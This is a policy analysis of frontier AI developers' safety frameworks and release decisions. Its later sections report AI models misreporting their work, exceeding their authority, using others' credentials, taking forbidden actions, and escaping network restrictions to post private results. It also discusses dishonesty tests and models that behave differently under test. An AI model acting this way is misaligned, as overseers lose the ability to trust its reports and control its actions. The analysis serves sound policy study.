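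Meta relaxed the stated consequences at the same time. According to its change log, the instruction for a critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. In the passage of the first version that METR reproduces, Meta promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk. Under version 2, Meta may continue developing a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, so it should still stop if no safeguards work. But Meta no longer uses the word "stop", and it now promises to secure a critical model's weights only as far as is "commercially practicable".

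The new version is also inconsistent about what to compare a model with. Meta defines its outcomes against a world without general-purpose AI, as Google does. But its definition of an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, lets the control group use "existing AI models". If the control group already has a capable chatbot, the new model will seem to add little, and Meta could again argue that the marginal risk is low.

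### Meta's pass marks

Meta publishes more numbers than Google does. Its cybersecurity testing starts with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This is a cautious first filter, because a model that succeeds on 13 percent of independent attempts has about a 75 percent chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten tries. A model that reaches 75 percent in any category counts as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it, until it has taken harder tests. It stays high risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

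Meta's example for biological safeguards is far less demanding. On BioTIER, a set of questions that includes material useful for making weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time when asked plainly and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models. It also requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, but it is difficult to see how a model that gave unsafe answers 60 percent of the time under attack could meet that requirement.

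Meta's Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, apply these standards. They assign the pre-safeguard rating, then decide whether to request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

Meta published the new framework alongside its safety report on Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the framework as "more rigorous". Meta had built its reputation in AI partly by publishing model weights, but it did not release those of the Muse models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

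Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) rated the model high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. Keeping the model closed made that conclusion easier to reach, because Meta could count protections that run on its own servers and had to consider only attackers who send the model prompts, not those who can retrain it.

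### xAI's numbers, and their disappearance

xAI, whose newer models carry the name SpaceXAI, once had the simplest release criteria of any large developer. METR singled out xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on benchmark scores. The framework of 30 December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), set two limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty had to stay below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

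MASK separates lying from being wrong. As Scale AI points out, a very knowledgeable model could score perfectly on accuracy tests and still be willing to deceive its users. In *The MASK Benchmark*, the tester first asks neutral questions to establish what the model believes, for instance that a company's drug failed its trial. The tester then gives the model a reason to lie, such as a request to write an upbeat press release for the company, and compares the answers. The model has lied if it contradicts its earlier belief, been honest if it repeats that belief, and been evasive if it dodges the question.

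Under xAI's limit, a model could lie in up to 499 of 1,000 such scenarios and still pass. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a passing model might answer honestly much less than half the time. Meta's sample criteria include a score of at least 40 percent on the same test. If that score is the share of answers that are not lies, Meta's limit is looser than xAI's.

xAI used this limit as its release criterion for loss of control, and a pass says little about that danger. MASK tests what a model writes when someone pushes it to lie. It does not test whether a model working by itself for hours would hide a mistake, disable a monitor or resist being shut down, or whether it is capable enough for any of this to matter. xAI acknowledged a further problem, that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A failing score is more informative, because a model that lies readily in an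 easy test gives its developer good reason to doubt what it reports about its own work.

One model failed to meet xAI's limit on dishonesty, which dates from the previous version of its framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of 20 August. The following week xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI explained that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for programming, so the score raised no serious concern. The post objects that a programming agent is just the kind of system for which loss of control is a worry. xAI's point about weaker capabilities is reasonable, but it supports a different criterion, one that combines honesty with capability.

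The biology limit was stricter and measured something closer to the danger, but it applied to the average across all questions. If a set contained 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine and pass. The result would not show whether those nine were all textbook trivia or included the step where a novice usually gets stuck. xAI developed the questions with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and kept them internal, which prevents other developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking how meaningful a pass is. The framework also allowed xAI to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, for example by giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted defenders.

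The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither number. xAI will go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework mentions risk tiers but does not list them, and assigns responsibility to "risk owners" without identifying who approves a release. The company still measures honesty, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on a variant called MASK-Rectified, but no published score on that test now determines whether a model is released.

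The old version's limits were poor, but anyone could see when a model had failed to meet them. The new version is more serious in other respects. In December xAI wrote that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and that it relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and added filters and monitoring. It also introduced a full risk assessment at least once a year.

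### Six other frameworks

The other developers have attracted less attention, and their documents vary more. The table follows METR's December 2025 comparison. All six companies decide for themselves whether to release a model.

| Developer | Capability thresholds | What sets the framework apart | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four levels, from low to critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | Judges the levels qualitatively, to stay flexible | Deployment and development |
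| Amazon | Critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Makes the development team responsible for applying safeguards | Deployment |
| G42 | Thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks | Includes help to someone with only introductory biology | Deployment and development |
| Naver | None | Covers loss of control as well as misuse | Deployment |
| NVIDIA | None; risk depends on capability, intended use and autonomy | Includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale | Development |
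| Cohere | None | Concentrates on everyday harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code | None |

Companies define the same risk labels differently. Microsoft rates a model high risk if it gives someone with a scientific or technical education meaningful help in making a known weapon, and critical if it makes such a weapon much easier for a person with few skills to produce. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for models that enable new kinds of weapon or can carry out the whole process of making a weapon by themselves. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen might therefore be critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI.

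Cohere's framework differs most from the others, which makes some sense because a developer that sells to businesses may do more good by preventing insecure code than by planning for a pandemic its models could not help cause. But nothing in the framework would require Cohere to notice if its models became more dangerous.

### Chinese developers

None of the twelve frameworks METR counted came from a Chinese company. Zhipu and MiniMax had promised one, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never had. According to the Carnegie Endowment article *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a separate Chinese set of AI Safety Commitments mirrors the one from Seoul.

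General commitments of this kind cannot replace a framework with thresholds, which would let outsiders see which test result would have stopped DeepSeek from publishing R1's weights. Such thresholds matter more for Chinese developers than for most, because several of them publish the weights of their best models.

### What can a release criterion mean for open weights?

Most of the criteria described so far allow a company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. That option is largely unavailable for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

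Google allows an exception to its security recommendations where it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The remaining risk of misuse must still be acceptable, and Google lists what its reviewers may consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, what other public models can do, and how often people have misused such models. For downloadable weights, safeguards count for little and wide availability counts against release. Google would therefore have to justify publishing a model above a critical level mainly by showing that similar models were already available or that misuse had been rare.

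Meta has a more demanding procedure. Before publishing weights, it would itself train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It would also test the safeguards against people able to retrain the model. The rating depends on the form of release, so a model can be acceptable as a product but not as a download. To publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta would have to show that its safeguards still worked after strangers retrained the model, which is much harder than showing that they work against clever prompts.

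A capability ceiling is the criterion that best fits open weights. The developer publishes a model only if it stays below the threshold even after determined retraining. Outsiders could check this claim because they would have the weights. However, the ceiling would need a wide margin, because people will keep combining the published model with better tools and training methods for years, and a test on release day measures only what they can do with it then.

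## How much discretion do the written frameworks leave?

A framework can run to dozens of pages and still leave a company free to release almost any model it likes. Several groups of researchers have graded the frameworks to see how much they settle in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these studies, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, released the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

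### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four dimensions that count equally. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers the limits it sets, risk treatment covers its safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who may challenge them. A framework could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and saying the company "will" do something earned more than saying it "may consider" it.

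Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

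The last column describes an imaginary company that copies the best provision its peers have written for each criterion. It would score 51 percent overall, almost three times the median. By this measure, governance is the strongest dimension and risk analysis the weakest, although their medians barely differ. Companies can copy good governance practices from banks and power stations, and a few have, such as G42, which promises annual external audits. But the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. The methods a company would need for risk analysis may not exist yet.

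The combined figure of 28 percent for risk analysis looks too low, because OpenAI alone scored that much and other companies beat it on some of the criteria. The overall figure of 51 percent may be too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion favours the graders' most generous judgements. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

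The results on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, bear most directly on discretion. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. None showed that its required safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for their own learning than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

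### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it covers the later rewrites by Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI's. Its reviewers, drawn from a panel of seven experts, gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not published a framework, got a D−, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams.

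The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely numerical, so the public had little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and they noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

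These findings largely agree with SaferAI's, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because the institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and evidence, though its panel did its own grading.

### What OpenAI's framework requires and what it permits

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified the clauses of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly each one pushes somebody to act. The weakest clauses only allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest require or forbid it, with no way around them.

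By this classification, OpenAI's framework requests tests for the three kinds of danger it tracks but does not demand any. Coggins and colleagues put only one clause in the strongest class, the one that prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking the leadership's decisions.

Their main conclusion, that the framework guarantees no safety measures, follows partly from their definitions. They call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by their definition no PDF can demand anything, so every voluntary framework would fail the same test. They also criticise OpenAI for prioritising only a few of the 24 categories in a general catalogue of AI risks, but the catalogue includes declining job quality and the welfare of AI systems, which there is little reason to cover in a document about mass casualties. Finally, they argue that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models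 with medium capability because it deleted the medium level from its framework. "Encourages" is too strong, since the deletion only permits such releases.

Their account of who can stop whom is more useful, and it is accurate. The chief executive makes the final decision on releases and decides what resources the safety work gets, and the framework does not require the board to review any decision.

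### What the grades can't show

SaferAI weighted its scores by its own view of what matters, and different weights would change the ranking. It ranked Meta slightly above Google because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google used more discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than frameworks, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Companies can also earn points for details that don't limit any release. Amazon, for example, got the best score for protecting model weights, 74 percent, partly because it named the encryption standards it uses.

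The graders also have positions of their own. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains that SaferAI built its rating system from its own risk management framework. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the SaferAI study, had earlier argued in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that AI risks should be assessed using conventional risk management. The low scores therefore partly reflect a view that the graders already held. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and another part of its index considers whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. None of this makes the findings wrong, and readers can check each of SaferAI's 780 scores against the quotations and reasoning it published.

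A grader who reads only a company's framework cannot tell whether the company does more or less than it promises. SaferAI, for example, recorded whether a company had set thresholds, but not whether they were too high to catch a dangerous model. Its scores for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are already out of date, because all four have replaced the frameworks it graded. A framework's text is still the right evidence for judging discretion, because it shows what a company could do without breaking its promises.

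### Five sources of discretion

The developers' frameworks leave room for judgement in five main ways, though not every framework contains all of them.

| Source of discretion | Example |
|---|---|
| Undefined standards | OpenAI may release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. |
| Thresholds the company interprets | OpenAI itself decided that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. |
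| Exceptions tied to competitors | Google may count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of a release. |
| Leadership's last word | OpenAI's chief executive may release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. |
| The power to amend | Anthropic removed its promise to pause before any model had made it pause. |

A company can combine these forms of discretion. Suppose it wants to release a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. It can judge that the model falls short of the threshold. If the evidence is too strong for that, it can judge its safeguards sufficient, and if its own experts disagree, the chief executive can overrule them. A rival's release of a similar model may give it another reason to go ahead. If the rule still forbids the release, the company can change the rule. Tightening one clause may therefore achieve little if the others still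 leave the company discretion.

Some discretion is useful. It let OpenAI treat Astra as Critical when a rigid test might have rated the model lower. The rationale for clauses about competitors is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues attribute this argument to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But such clauses could also contribute to the race to the bottom that Anthropic feared in 2023.

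### How companies use the power to amend

The power to amend is the broadest of the five, because a company can use it to change any other clause. METR found an update policy in all twelve frameworks, including the three with no conditions for halting deployment.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, to see how the companies had used this power. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, such as to a companion document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, which Zhu counts separately. Together, the new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber those that were weakened, removed or moved. But a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost limit on what the company may release, so these totals are a poor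 measure of whether a framework became stricter overall.

Readers often could not learn of these changes from the companies' own accounts. Where companies published a changelog or announcement, they did not describe 64 percent of the substantive changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. Even if mentioning the general kind of commitment affected is counted as enough, they still missed 30 percent. Google, for example, once defined a threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

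On the strict standard, the companies' accounts missed 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. On the lenient standard, they missed 33 and 30 percent, so any evidence that companies are quieter about bad news depends largely on which standard is used. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because language models helped with the first round of classification and carried out all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently.

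An amendment can also make a framework stricter. OpenAI's planned rewrite may do so, since the monitoring the company introduced in August already adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI will still decide how strict the new document is.

### Is the science too immature for fixed numbers?

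Companies reply that nobody yet knows enough to set firm numerical limits. Cohere's framework leaves out the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, partly because the company considers studies of how likely these capabilities are to cause harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". In an earlier version of its framework, Google declined to set explicit limits on acceptable risk for its misalignment thresholds because those thresholds were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Meta wrote that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

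Aviation has such a limit. American and European regulators accept a system failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the number from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

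The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses numerical risk goals more loosely, to guide regulation rather than as limits in each plant's licence. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already face from other accidents. Its staff also use a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and power supplies.

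AI developers cannot copy either method directly. There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to derive a limit, and attackers, unlike pumps, deliberately look for new ways to cause failures. Suppose a company accepted a 1 percent chance per year that its model would help someone cause a catastrophe, and that 1,000 people a year tried. Each person's chance of success would have to stay below about 1 in 100,000. The company could not show that it had met that target, because it doesn't know how many people will try or how often dangerous advice leads to a working weapon. At present, a limit on the overall probability of catastrophe would be based mostly on guesses.

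The reply is much less convincing as a defence of standards like "sufficiently". A company can say how much risk it would accept before it can measure the risk precisely. Stelling and colleagues give the example of an annual chance below 1 percent of more than $500 million in economic damage. Even if nobody could verify that a company was within such a limit, outsiders would notice if the company raised it.

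Companies can also set numerical thresholds for things they already measure. OpenAI has indicative thresholds for its biology tests, and Meta has pass marks for refusals. Such thresholds can mislead, as xAI's limit on dishonesty did, and they are hard to compare because each company tests differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes common criteria for deciding when a model gives too much help with weapons, using standard descriptions of the attackers and their resources.

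A rule can also be definite without containing a number. Aviation regulators require that no single failure destroy an airliner, however unlikely the failure. An AI company could similarly promise not to release a model that gives dangerous help when any one of its safeguards fails, and test this by switching off each safeguard in turn.

The immaturity of the science can justify only undefined standards and thresholds that need interpretation. Better measurements would not remove an exception based on competitors' actions, stop a chief executive from overruling the experts or prevent a company from rewriting its rules. Those clauses concern who decides, and companies could narrow them now, for instance by promising that no amendment will loosen the rules for a model already in testing. Aircraft makers cannot loosen the one-in-a-billion standard when a new design misses it, so they have to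 redesign the aircraft.

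## Which models have been held back or limited for safety reasons?

Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious than their rules require. In at least three cases since the summer of 2025, a developer has held back a model or limited who could use it without citing a threshold in its own framework. These decisions were voluntary, unlike the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which the US government forced in June 2026.

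| Model | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave | Was that reason in its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | The weights | About three weeks past the planned date | More safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas" | The framework required tests, but OpenAI named no threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General access; selected organisations could use it | Nine weeks, until Anthropic released a newer model with safeguards | Hacking ability | No |
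| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | The whole model | Still unreleased in early December; a successor came after seven weeks | Dishonesty about its actions and exceeding its authority | No threshold covers either |

### OpenAI's open-weight model

On 31 March 2025 OpenAI promised to publish the weights of a reasoning model within the year, its first open release since GPT-2. It then postponed the launch twice. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to an unexpected research advance that needed more time, according to ActuIA. In July, days before the new launch date, he said instead that the team needed more time for safety tests and that he did not know how much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model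 in years*).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then three months old, called for tests of dangerous capabilities before a release like this, so OpenAI may have delayed only to finish tests it had already committed to. But Altman did not mention the framework's High threshold or say what result would have kept the weights private.

Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave the most specific explanation when he wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model once people had downloaded it. That is a good reason to do extra testing on any open model, including one well below the High threshold, but we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have considered too dangerous to publish.

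### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most of its customers could not use. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

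Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy could hardly have required it, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The policy's other thresholds would not have stopped a general release either. Anthropic assessed the model against each one and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. For known weapons, it relied on its classifiers to keep the risk "very low but not negligible". It found the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

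One of these findings depended on how Anthropic read its own rule. The threshold for novel weapons then applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they all make such a team more productive. It had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, so it judged the model by that standard and said it would probably revise the text, which it did seven weeks later in version 3.3. Experts who tested the model supported the finding. They thought it was strong at combining published knowledge but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial of catastrophic scenarios, neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical flaws. Still, Anthropic had judged the model by a different threshold from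 the published one, which was the only one outsiders had.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet regulations. The framework sets a lower bar for catastrophe, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly do that much damage. But Anthropic explains the release decision by citing what the model did in cyber tests, and does not mention the framework.

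On 9 June Anthropic opened access to the general public, but for a newer model, which it released in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Anthropic was now restricting some of a model's functions instead of the whole model, much as OpenAI would later do with GPT-6 Astra. In April Anthropic had written that its findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. It had not set a level of protection that would end the restriction, so outsiders had no standard against which to check Fable 5 in June.

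### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

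Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls laziness. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds it lacks the password for a database it needs. A lazy agent gives up, while a very persistent one might look for a password in somebody else's files, use it, and report that the repair went smoothly. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and OpenAI concluded that the model had moved too far towards the second kind of behaviour.

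OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave. OpenAI's published framework has no threshold for this, because its tracked categories all concern capabilities. The closest entries are long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, two of the research categories OpenAI listed in April 2025, and neither has a threshold.

OpenAI could nevertheless have reached the same decision through the framework. GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, and a more capable version would presumably have got the same rating. OpenAI would then have needed to show that its safeguards were sufficient, even against a model acting on its own initiative. That is harder to show for a model that is skilled at hacking, exceeds its authority and misreports what it did. But OpenAI did not explain its decision this way. In September Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and in November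 OpenAI wrote of holding it back to meet "our safety standards". On the public evidence, OpenAI based the decision on an unpublished standard outside the framework's thresholds.

The standard seems to have been partly a comparison with the previous model. This has some appeal, because a company can notice that a model has got worse without first deciding how much dishonesty is tolerable, but the standard is only as good as the earlier model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely in simulations than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain.

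OpenAI does not seem to apply the comparison strictly either. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra. In the new model's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when describing its work. That is also a decline in honest reporting, though it may well have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, and OpenAI may have been right to accept it. Without the scores for both models and the level OpenAI required, outsiders cannot tell why one passed and the other failed.

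OpenAI withheld only the larger model in the 6.1 generation. It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference that week, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to investigate the causes of the withheld model's bad behaviour and to train further GPT-6 models from the same base. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of them.

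The decision was separate from a pause under way at the time, which did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. After a research model got through a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Restraint that no rule required

Safety frameworks have changed what companies did in some cases. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold it had published, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. Some of the most visible restraint was not required by a framework, but that doesn't make the frameworks useless, because they set a minimum and companies can do more.

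I think the cases show that the minimum was in the wrong place, or at least incomplete. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, although OpenAI, Google and Amazon did, and OpenAI had none for an agent that doesn't reliably follow its instructions. When these problems became serious enough to hold back a model, each company had to decide without a rule.

Neither company has since written down the rule it applied. None of Anthropic's three later amendments to its policy added a threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's planned rewrite had not appeared by early December. Either company could release a model with the same problem without breaching a published threshold.

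The frameworks may still have helped indirectly. They gave companies a reason to hire testers, build classifiers and expect a formal review before each launch, and a company that does these things is more likely to notice a problem its rules don't cover. Nobody knows what the same companies would have done without the frameworks, so their effect can't be measured.

### Other reasons to hold back a model

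A company that withholds a model for safety reasons may also gain from doing so, and public documents rarely show how much each motive mattered. Anthropic wrote only that its decision on Mythos Preview was "largely" due to the model's cyber capabilities.

Marketing and limited computing capacity are both plausible motives in that case, but neither explains the terms of access very well. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, and exclusive access may attract important customers. Limited capacity would also have meant a few users at first and many more once the company could serve them. But a company that was only short of chips would have little reason to care whether its partners used the model for cybersecurity or accounting, or to block hacking and biology in Fable 5 after opening the model to everyone.

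The appeal of scarcity explains much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, since news that a model misleads its users attracts few customers. The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI made the announcement a day before a conference where it has often launched products for software developers, a market in which it competes with Anthropic. But the commercial damage may have been smaller than it looked, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and GPT-6.1 Sol to launch, and it expected its next models to be more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra later beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

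Fear of liability could have played a part in both decisions. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could have cited Anthropic's own evidence that the model was capable of such attacks. For OpenAI, the risk was that an agent exceeding its authority could damage a customer's systems and then conceal the damage. No public evidence shows how much weight either company gave to liability. But OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that satisfied its customers but endangered other people. Mythos Preview was closer to that case, so Anthropic's restraint is more informative.

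Public scrutiny was intense when OpenAI made its decision. Days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two American agencies, and the breach of Hugging Face had happened only two months before. Releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been hard to defend. Government pressure was more mixed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* noted that politicians in both parties supported limits on AI, but that President Trump, who was due to meet executives from OpenAI and other developers the next day, had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that companies should manage safety risks themselves. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could strengthen that argument by publicly holding back a model.

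Competition gave OpenAI a reason to launch its open-weight model sooner. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese developers of open models. This pressure makes a purely commercial motive for the delay less likely, unless the model wasn't ready. OpenAI had already delayed the model once for reasons unrelated to safety.

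If a company has published a threshold in advance, its motive for holding back a model matters less, because outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. Without a published threshold, they have to guess whether the company would show the same restraint when it had more to lose.

### Withheld from the public, used inside the company

A developer can keep using a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the public learned that it would not be given access. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, because it was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that early versions had in rare cases taken clearly forbidden actions.

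An unreleased OpenAI model that became known in May 2026 for its mathematics ignored an instruction to keep some test results private. It hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI took the model down, improved its safeguards, then returned it to internal use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. One employee called the withdrawal a sacrifice because it slowed the company's own research. OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported. Because neither model had been available to the public, a list of delayed releases would omit both.

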